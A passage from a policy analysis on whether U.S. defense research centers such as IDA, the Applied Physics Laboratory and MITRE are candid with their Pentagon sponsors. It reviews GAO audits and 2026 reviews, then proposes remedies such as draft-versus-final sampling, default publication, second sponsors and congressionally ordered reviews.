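These audits are useful for finding weak management, but of little use for judging how candid the centers are with their sponsors. Conflict-of-interest policies cover financial and family ties, and a customer may be satisfied with a report because it is excellent or because it is flattering. GAO didn't report comparing drafts with final versions or asking whether researchers had dropped a question because they expected trouble. The 2022 audit also left out classified contract documents, including the justification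 for IDA's codes center, which the National Security Agency sponsors.

The 2019 and 2022 audits didn't assess UARCs such as the Applied Physics Laboratory. A UARC's sponsor doesn't have to approve every job in advance, so the laboratory has more room to choose its work and customers. For example, the Navy is the Applied Physics Laboratory's main sponsor, but in July 2026 the Air Force gave the laboratory a $199 million engineering contract for the Sentinel nuclear missile (Jamison 2026, *Johns Hopkins APL Secures $199M Air Force Sentinel Contract*). Having more customers should make it easier for the laboratory to disappoint one of them, although the Navy and the Air Force both answer to the same defense secretary. An auditor would also have fewer approvals to examine.

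### Remedies

The Pentagon assessed its research organizations in 2026, with advice from an independent panel and visits to 30 percent of its FFRDCs and 33 percent of its UARCs. It found no case for merging or closing them, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*. But Joseph Jewell, who led the review, also supervises the centers. The review's recommendations concerned buildings, staffing and efficiency. In March, Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) described another proposed review, which would check whether the centers duplicate or compete with commercial work. Neither review was designed to assess whether the centers are truthful with their sponsors.

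A review of candor could give cleared outsiders a random sample of finished tests and let them compare the first drafts with the final reports. The sample needn't be large. If a sponsor had softened one report in ten, the chance that a random sample of 22 would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

If a center had softened its findings in one of every fifty projects, a review of 22 projects would have about a 36 percent chance of including at least one of them. GAO examined that many projects in 2019, though it chose them for variety and was studying other questions. Reviewers would still miss anything that engineers had softened before the first draft, so they would also need to interview the engineers privately.

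Unclassified reports could be released by default. A sponsor would have 60 days to give a written reason for withholding one, after which the center could publish it. CERT/CC already treats software companies roughly this way. Under such a rule, the Army would at least have had to defend its decision on the Iraq study in 2005. Sponsors could get around the rule by classifying more work or by asking for a spoken briefing instead of a report. The department also has fewer people to handle releases. In August 2025 it announced that it would lay off nearly 80 percent of the staff at its technical library and keep 40 people (Defense One, 2025).

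A center with two sponsors can offend one and still pay its staff. A second sponsor would help most where one agency has a strong interest in the result, as the National Security Agency does in the frontier model review, because it helps set the benchmark and also wants to use the models. The second sponsor should be outside the Defense Department, because two defense offices have the same boss. Even so, having more than one sponsor does not protect a center from a hostile administration. MITRE had several sponsors in 2025, and the cancellations came from several of them at once because the pressure came from the White House.

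*Reporting to Congress.* Congress created the weapons-testing office in 1983 because it didn't trust what the Pentagon was telling it about new weapons. The law requires a yearly report from the office and its approval before a major weapon goes into full production. Neither requirement prevented the 2025 cuts. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, Hegseth told her in August 2025 that the testing office was overseeing 251 programs, and two days later the testing office removed 94 of them from its list. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* has since reviewed the reorganization and IDA's role in supporting the testing office, but IDA had lost the work long before.

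Congress may have more influence when it chooses the question. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2017 required an independent review of an Air Force aircrew training program, and Project Air Force conducted the review. Congress could likewise order a center to check the classified benchmark for frontier models and send the full report to the intelligence committees and the National Security Agency on the same day. The public still wouldn't see the report, but the agency would no longer decide whether the benchmark was checked or whether anyone outside the executive branch read the findings.
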